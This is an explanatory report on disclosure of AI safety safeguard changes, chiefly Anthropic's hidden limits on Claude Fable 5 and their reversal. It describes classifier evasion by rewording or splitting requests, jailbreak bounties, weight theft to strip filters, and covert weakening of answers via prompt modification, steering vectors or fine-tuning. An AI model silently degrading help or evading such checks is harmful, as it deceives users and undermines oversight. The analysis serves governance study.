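# Public disclosure of changes to AI developers' safety safeguards: its purpose, its limits and its record

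## Safeguards and the documents that describe them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, limit what those models will do and who may use them. These limits are called safeguards, or guardrails. A safeguard may stop a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, or keep a powerful model away from customers the company has not vetted. The companies also publish documents in which they describe their safeguards and say when they will strengthen them.

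Safeguards and the documents that describe them change, sometimes every few weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main document of this kind, went through five versions between February and July 2026. Disclosing a change means telling someone outside the company about it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it made visible hidden limits on the use of its model Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development (work on the most capable AI). The value of disclosure depends on what changed and who learns of it.

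### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can first add safeguards during training, the process in which a model learns from data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes several methods. A developer can remove dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns it. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards. It can also try to suppress knowledge the model already has, though this "unlearning" often fails under pressure and can damage other abilities. These safeguards are hard to see from outside. For example, a user who gets a poor answer about virology cannot easily tell whether the model is withholding information or doesn't have it.

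A second place for safeguards is the traffic between user and model. Developers use classifiers, separate models that pick out the requests or answers a safeguard should act on. Anthropic published a plan for such a system in October 2024. One classifier reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can step in before the answer is complete. In slower checks afterwards, a small, cheap model scans the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model.

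Once a classifier flags a request, the developer can block the answer or pass the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback, whose reply may look normal to the user. Classifiers err in both directions. A filter against biological weapons may flag a vaccine researcher's harmless question (a false positive), while an attacker may get through by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, as Bengio and colleagues report. Setting the classifier to act on weaker signs of danger catches more attackers but also blocks more researchers. A company can change that setting without changing any published document.

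Rules on access are a third kind of safeguard. A developer can release a model to a small group first, or offer it only through an online service it controls. Access rules can also loosen other safeguards. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and in its 2024 plan it proposed to vet such partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Two customers can therefore use the same model, under the same name, with different limits.

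The last place is inside the company, where security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's filters and modify it to weaken its trained refusals. The controls that Anthropic planned in 2024 included a rule that no single employee could open up access to the weights, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Customers never encounter these safeguards, so they would not notice if the company relaxed one.

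None of the four is reliable alone, so developers combine them in the hope that one layer will stop what another lets through. News of a change to a single layer can therefore mislead. If a developer loosened a filter and tightened its monitoring in the same week, a reader who heard only about the filter would underestimate how well protected the model was.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then commitment

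A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rely on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to applying safeguard Y, usually before release, if a test shows that a model has ability X. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

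*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes a clear example from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if, compared with the tools of 2021, it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) real help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then holds back release until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

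An edit of a few words can be material, meaning that it changes what a commitment like this requires. OpenAI would make a material change if it dropped chemical weapons from the sentence, or promised only to "consider" holding back release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, counts a change as material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. In May 2025 Anthropic made a similarly small edit to a footnote about which attackers its stronger security standard did not have to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded sophisticated insiders generally, along with state-compromised ones.

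Developers can rarely say for certain whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025 several could not rule out that new models had done so, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Commitments to apply safeguards are also not always binding. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic repeated its promise not to train or release models without safeguards that kept risk below acceptable levels. Since February 2026 its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if others do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The policy also requires a public list of safety goals, the Frontier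 Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes these as goals without hard commitments.

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks. The dates below come from the collection that Zhu assembled in September 2026.

| Developer | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
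| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | No later version |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (at first Frontier AI Framework) | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
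| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (at first Risk Management Framework) | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | No later version |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | No later version |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | No later version |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | No later version |

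Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. The twelve documents differ a good deal. When METR compared them in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Magic and xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores, while Cohere discussed everyday harms such as insecure computer code.

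METR proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR's tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of those twenty as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

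### System cards, risk reports and records of change

A framework covers models that may not exist yet. When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risk from all its models together. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each must give the company's view of the risk that remains after its safeguards and cover noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from the previous report. Risk reports are therefore among the few documents in which a developer has promised to record changes to its safeguards as well as its policy, though the record can appear months after a change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the Responsible Scaling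 Policy since the previous report, including two revised thresholds.

Readers depend on two kinds of record to follow changes to the documents. A changelog is the developer's own list of what it changed in a document or product. A redline is a copy of a document with every change from the previous version marked. Anthropic publishes both. In its changelog entry for 26 May 2026, the company said it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to check the redline to find out whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. But a redline, as Zhu points out, marks every altered word without indicating which changes matter. Other developers describe a revision only in general prose, typically in a blog post, and some revisions have come with no explanation.

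Developers can also keep records of changes to their goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially modified. One goal was to build an internal system that could match outside hackers working for rewards at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026 and took it off the list of goals on 19 October, but anyone can still check what the company set out to do.

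### Who learns of a change

A developer can disclose a change to the user it affects, to the public in a document, or privately to a regulator or an outside tester. Each can happen without the others. A system card might mention a new filter that the developer never identifies to users when it acts. An on-screen message might tell a user that a filter has acted even though no published document mentions it. A developer might also give a regulator a revised framework that it shares with no one else.

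Users most need to be told, at the time of use, when a safeguard has acted on their request. For example, a programmer's question might trigger a classifier, so that a weaker model answers it. If she knows this, she can reword the question, report a false positive or use another company's model. Otherwise, she may assume the weaker answer is the best the product can do and build on it. A general statement in a long system card does little for her, because she cannot learn from it whether the safeguard acted on her question.

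The public depends on published disclosure, which is a general statement in a public document that a safeguard exists or has changed. Researchers can compare the new text with the old and test whether the safeguard works as described. Journalists can ask the company why it made the change. Businesses can consider the change when choosing a supplier, and legislators can judge whether voluntary promises are enough. All of them rely on the developer's own description, which may be vague and may leave out details that would help an attacker.

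Those details can go to regulators and testers in private. A tester who knows which requests a classifier tends to miss can check whether the developer has fixed the problem, but publishing the same list would help people trying to evade the classifier. A regulator with the legal power can demand an explanation or impose a penalty. The European Union's code of practice has developers send updated frameworks to its AI Office, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs.

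When a developer discloses something privately, everyone else has to trust the recipient, unless the recipient is allowed to speak publicly. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem for its risk reports. The company cuts some material from the public version, for reasons including trade secrets and public safety, and commits to disclosing that each cut exists. It is to give outside reviewers a version with few or no cuts, and it asks them to publish their own assessment, including whether they think the cuts were reasonable. The policy requires such a review when a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the cuts are so large that readers of the public version can't judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that approves the choice of reviewers, can also require an outside review, though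 that review may stay private.

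## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 and their reversal

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a public system card that Claude Fable 5 would give weaker help with frontier AI development. Users whose requests triggered this safeguard would see no sign of it. Within two days, after fierce criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible to users but kept the restriction.

### The release of 9 June

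Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both. In April the company had withheld the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to that group as an upgrade and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to everyone else.

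In its launch post, Anthropic said it would discuss each of the new safeguards, and it described three classifiers, one for cybersecurity, one for biology and chemistry, and one for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see a message saying so. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and warned of some false positives.

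The company left a fourth safeguard out of the post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that it was on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic wrote there that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

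Anthropic gave three examples of affected work: pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds a new model its data in the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Most programmers never do any of this. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

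Those organisations could still have encountered the limits often. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly a third of it. The true share was probably lower, because AI companies probably send far more traffic than the average customer, but the small overall figure is a poor guide to the experience of someone whose job is training models.

### How the limits worked

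A different model answered requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology, but here Fable 5 itself would keep answering, with reduced capability. Anthropic named three methods for reducing it, all known techniques with many harmless uses.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Suppose a user asks for a detailed plan to spread training over 10,000 chips. Before passing the request on, the developer's system could add an instruction to keep the answer general. The user would see only their own request and a general answer.

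Steering vectors change a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. To make one, researchers can run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as expert answers and mediocre ones, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*. The developer can then replace the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αv*, which pushes the answer towards one of the two kinds. The number *α* sets the strength of the push.

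Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA, a common version, adjusts a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers, using two thin grids that might hold about 65,000 numbers in total. A developer could train an add-on of this size to make the model worse at one subject, and attach it only for certain requests.

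Anthropic introduced the three methods with the words "such as", so it may have used others. In the passage Willison quoted, it did not explain how it recognised the requests, how much weaker the answers would be or why it hid the limits.

### Safety or competition

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction. Citing section 6.1 ("Acceleration dynamics") of its February 2026 Risk Report, it repeated the concern that Claude might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company was also concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it remained uncertain how severe these risks were. In February, Anthropic had judged the risk from its models to be low in each category it examined, and had called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to that judgement.

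Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

Many critics thought Anthropic was protecting its lead. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models (those whose weights anyone can download), made this argument in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects. He found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent. He thought the hidden limits looked far more like a way to keep a competitive position, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well.

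Goldman (2026) collected other reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

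Howard's objection weakens half of Anthropic's reason for the limits. Anthropic reported in the system card that its staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work, so the limits could slow AI development elsewhere but would do little to slow it at Anthropic.

Developers with weak safeguards remain a concern despite this objection, but the restriction did not apply only to them. Anthropic defined the limits by the subject of the request, so a developer with excellent safeguards would have received the same weakened help as a careless one. The company planned to let vetted users past the filters for cybersecurity and biology, but in the launch post it offered AI developers nothing similar.

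Anthropic's safety framework did not call for the limits either. In the same system card, the company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its capability threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic was free to add a safeguard before the model reached the threshold, but it was not carrying out an if-then commitment. Anthropic even calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in the revised card.

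However, Anthropic had published its worry about acceleration four months before the release, so it did not invent the reason to fit the product. It also has no easy way to check how careful a rival is, which may explain why it restricted a whole subject. Anthropic would have wanted these limits whether it feared careless rivals or successful ones. Both fears probably played a part, and the published documents can't show which mattered more.

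### The reversal of 10 and 11 June

Criticism began within hours of the release. Some came from open-source researchers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed approach, but Goldman also found critics among AI safety experts who usually side with the company. One critic, Behnam Neyshabur, had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. Earlier in the year, developers had also accused the company of quietly making changes that worsened its programming tool, Claude Code.

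Critics knew about the limits because Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card, where, Gizmodo noted, the company was upfront about what it was trying to do. People were angry because they could not use the general statement on page 13 to tell whether a particular answer had been affected. Lambert complained in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field. Others feared that the limits would spoil academic tests of the model.

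Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic backed down and apologised, telling reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer explanation that the company posted on X from its developer account, ClaudeDevs.

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits only when it gave them up. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. With a hidden safeguard, it said, it could target the limits more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now said that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why.

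Fable 5 no longer answers flagged requests. In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) answers instead, and the user sees which model replied. Developers whose programs send requests through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason and a category. Their program can then try another model, or they can choose in advance to have Anthropic pass such requests on automatically. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch to another model is automatic and users can't turn it off, but the system reports each case.

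So the change did more than add a message to the old limits. A developer who would have received a weakened answer from Fable 5 might now receive none, unless they had arranged a fallback. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5's other filters were already oversensitive. On the day of the reversal, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

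Anthropic did not lift the restriction. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert got the classifier he had asked for. In a note added to his essay on 11 June, he praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully address the broken trust.

### What Anthropic changed in the system card

On 11 June Anthropic published a revised system card with a changelog at the front. Six of that day's seven entries are routine. The company credited the Center for AI Safety for its part in a virology test, corrected its description of one chart, and replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several other charts. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a test of running a business, changed British spellings to American ones and tidied the formatting.

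The last entry concerns the safeguards for frontier AI development. Anthropic explains that the card had described their initial version, and that the company has now updated both their behaviour and their descriptions. It then lists four edits.

The main edit is a rewrite of section 1.5, where the hidden limits had appeared. The table compares the new text with the old passage as people quoted it at the time.

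| | Original card, 9 June | Revised card, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from an Opus model, or a refusal |
| What the user sees | No sign of the safeguard | The name of the model that answered, or a reason for the refusal |
| How it works | Prompt modification, steering vectors, parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Classifiers, with fallback or blocking |
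| Examples of affected work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | The same three |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figures; most AI development and research should be unaffected |
| Reason | Avoiding the acceleration of AI development, especially by developers with weaker safeguards | The same |

The missing estimate matters because Anthropic had just warned of more false positives, so readers had good reason to want a new figure for how many requests the visible safeguard would catch. Section 1.5 no longer has an estimate, and Anthropic does not mention the deletion in the changelog, where it describes the edit only as an update "to reflect a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model".

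Anthropic made two smaller edits to section 2.4.3.1, which assesses the risk that a Claude model might undermine research at other AI developers. A safeguard that secretly weakened help with such research was awkward to discuss there. Anthropic removed a footnote on the alignment of models running the earlier safeguards (roughly, whether such models behave as their developer intends) because it was "no longer relevant". The changelog describes the footnote's subject but doesn't quote it. Anthropic also deleted the word "further" to make clear that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's others.

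The fourth edit is to section 7.6, on model welfare (the question of whether an AI system can be harmed), where Anthropic kept an account of the first version. Early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated failures of reasoning in Mythos 5, and the model showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase these signs. Anthropic also interviewed Claude models about the safeguards during development. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some concerns.

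Anthropic therefore confirms in Section 7.6 that an earlier version existed and involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which means changing the model's abilities while it was in use. But it does not mention there or in the changelog that it had hidden this from users, though the changelog links to a post by ClaudeDevs, the account on which the company announced the change.

A reader who skips the card's changelog could easily get the history wrong. The cover is still dated 9 June. In section 2.4.3.1, Anthropic writes that it has had measures against rivals' use of the model "as of the release of Fable 5", and refers readers to section 1.5 for a description. That section now describes the visible fallback, which Anthropic introduced only after the release.

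Readers now know the original wording mainly from people who copied it. Willison's excerpt includes the estimate of affected traffic but starts after the reference to the Risk Report. Lambert's excerpt in Interconnects includes that reference but stops before the estimate. Anyone comparing the old passage with the new one has to combine the two excerpts. A redline would make this unnecessary. Anthropic publishes redlines for its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the system card has only the changelog.

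### After the withdrawal

The visible safeguard had only just begun to work when Fable 5 became unavailable. On Friday 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both new models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

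The dispute that delayed Fable 5 was about cybersecurity, not AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributed the model's return to a single new filter, which blocked a technique for finding and exploiting software flaws that Amazon researchers had flagged. Anthropic updated the system card once during the suspension, on 25 June, to correct its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", repair a link and fix the description of a test. None of these corrections concerns the safeguards for frontier AI development, so there is no sign that Anthropic changed those safeguards for the July return.

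The record is thinner for the later models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, again with a less restricted Mythos counterpart. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives biology and cybersecurity as examples when it introduces the extra safeguards. The summary for Fable 5 gave the same two examples when the limits on AI development were certainly in force, so the absence of those limits from the later summary is no evidence that Anthropic had dropped them.

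Fable 5.2, the next version, still has safeguards that can affect its performance. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports the model's test scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. An engineer cannot learn from that general note whether a question about training infrastructure will still trigger a safeguard. If Anthropic has kept to the arrangement it made in June, the engineer will find out from a message or a refusal after asking the question.

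## The view that disclosure puts pressure on developers to keep their safeguards strong

After people read the Fable 5 system card and complained, Anthropic agreed within two days to tell users when its limits on the model had been triggered. No regulator had required this. Anthropic's leaders believe that this kind of pressure can go well beyond correcting one bad decision and raise safety standards across the industry, as long as developers state their standards publicly and admit when they change them.

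Suppose a developer announces that it will have a safeguard in place by a certain date. Missing the date would be embarrassing, so its staff work harder to meet it. Job candidates, customers and journalists compare the company with its rivals, and the rivals copy the safeguard so as not to look careless. Once several companies have it, lawmakers can require it of everybody, because nobody can still claim that it is impossible. Quiet changes would undermine these pressures, because a company that could lower its target without anyone noticing would have nothing to be embarrassed about.

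In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the top", in which careful companies use "market-like forces" to spread their practices. Anthropic had given much the same reasoning on 24 February 2026, in an unsigned post announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and judged how well each part had worked since 2023.

### From a public promise to a law

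The risk of embarrassment pushes a company to meet a goal only if its staff know the goal and its leaders would hate to miss it. Anthropic omits some details from its public roadmap, but the company says all full-time employees get the complete version (Anthropic, 2026). Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published expanded reporting rules that gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible breach.

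Anthropic's best evidence for this step is its set of classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. The company says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, and that in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards they belong to, known as ASL-3. This is plausible, because a classifier that checks live conversations needs work from many teams with other priorities, and a public standard gives them a reason to put it first. But the policy at the time also made the safeguards a condition of launching a sufficiently capable model, so a team that wanted to release its model had to wait for them. The episode therefore doesn't show how hard the company would have worked if the only consequence of failure had been bad press.

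For pressure on other companies, Amodei relies most on hiring. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them, and after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". This could well work where several employers compete for the same few researchers. But Amodei refers only to a "practice X", so outsiders can't check which practices spread or who adopted them.

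Customers press for strong safeguards less reliably. Amodei claims only that something similar sometimes happens with them, and they can also press for weaker safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October that biologists joked about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards were, and that rivals sometimes used this to win business. The critics of Fable 5 pushed in the same direction, since they wanted its safeguard made visible or removed. Disclosure strengthens safeguards only if the people who hear about a change want strong ones, and a customer whose harmless question has just triggered a filter may well want a weaker one.

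Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own (three months for OpenAI, eight for Google DeepMind). Anthropic's influence on later frameworks is harder to establish. Seven of the twelve published frameworks first appeared in February 2025, when companies were due to publish the frameworks they had promised governments at the Seoul summit. That promise explains the timing more simply than a fear of losing recruits to Anthropic, though the earlier frameworks had shown the governments what to ask for.

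The classifiers are better evidence of copying than a document is, because a working filter takes more effort to imitate. Anthropic says some other companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. Even CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

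California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from the largest developers, and Anthropic counts this as a success for the example it set. But writing a framework is one of the easier items on the company's list, and Anthropic concedes that governments have acted slowly on AI safety despite rapid advances in the technology. Change came faster in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and by November a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The order of events is consistent with his argument, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's example influenced the White House.

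Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was unpersuaded that AI companies should police themselves. Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he thought that technology follows the money unless regulation changes what is profitable, and he noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the field by being ahead.

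### What version 3.0 gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic relied on more than the threat of public embarrassment to keep its safeguards strong. It had promised to hold back training or release if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped that promise for the stronger safeguards that future models may need, and gave three reasons.

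Anthropic could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that each crossing would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models began passing most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. However, passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

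The political climate had also changed, with governments putting competitiveness and growth first. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models were probably more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights against the world's most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could technically have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

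Anthropic turned to goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It must now publish a roadmap of such goals and regular risk reports, and it has said it will openly grade its own progress. Some firmer promises remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and the company says on its roadmap page that its protections against chemical and biological weapons will stay at least as rigorous as they were in February.

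Under the old promise, Anthropic was supposed to stop a model if a safeguard was missing. Now, if it misses a roadmap goal, it has to admit it, which the company says would "reflect poorly" on it, as GovAI notes. There is a decent case for the milder penalty, because a company that has to stop work once its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is still below it. If a bad finding leads only to an embarrassing paragraph in a risk report, the people writing the report can be franker. But they and the managers who decide how much effort a goal deserves can also accept that embarrassment more easily than a halted model.

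### One goal from February to October

Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks shows the new arrangement at its best. The company runs a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for finding ways past its classifiers, and hundreds of people have taken part. On 19 February 2026, it set a goal of using an internal method to match or beat the participants' combined results by 1 January 2027. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. The test, which it named in advance, was a report on whether its own findings were more substantial in aggregate than those from the bounty.

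Anthropic describes the result in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of finished and altered goals. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic met its target almost three months early.

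A missed deadline would have been obvious to anyone who had read the goal in February. Readers can also use the February wording to find gaps in the result. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic reported covers only biological ones. Anthropic had also promised to match the outsiders' collective abilities. The 24 contests counted only the best human attempt at each question, whereas a crowd may find many different weaknesses in a classifier. Anthropic assessed its own work and says it will publish a longer account.

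Four other goals from February have left the roadmap as well.

| Goal set on 19 February 2026 | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April, with new goals for each |
| Report on how keeping customers' data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal |
| Publish proposals for AI policy | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
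| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
| Match the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

One of the two security projects, a test of how Anthropic's work would run under extreme security, was delayed. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the staff and money for other security work. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project but had not focused on physical security controls as planned.

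Anthropic did worse on its goal for Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company had said it would regularly check a sample of its training data against the document and thoroughly test its own arguments that the models behave as intended. By October it had done less of that testing than it meant to, and it had stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. The roadmap's alignment section now has no dated goal, only a plan to keep the public Constitution up to date.

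### Who holds Anthropic to its goals

On its roadmap page, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it can't carry it out, but readers have to trust its account of why it dropped the Constitution goal. The main objection to this approach is that a company has not bound itself to much if it sets a goal, grades it and may rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company promises to make a good argument, and "They decide what is a good argument." He concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

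Amodei conceded part of this in his September essay, writing of the company's system cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Version 3.0 fits the pressure argument poorly. Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it at length, and it kept the change when critics objected. Five weeks later, after readers had pointed out two unclear passages, Anthropic published version 3.1, which defined one threshold more clearly and stated explicitly that the company could pause development even where the policy did not require it. By Anthropic's own account, neither edit changed much.

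In October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, publicly raised the matter with Anthropic. He was dissatisfied with the company's response to criticism of a leaked AI bill it had drafted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of nine complaints. One was that version 3.0 abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Another was that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which had "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

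Amodei answered on 21 October. He accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the leaked bill, but defended both frameworks, saying Anthropic needed the flexibility. He then listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. One was to keep its first Mythos-class models, which it had in February, from general release until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were in place. Constantin reported that Amodei thought this had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

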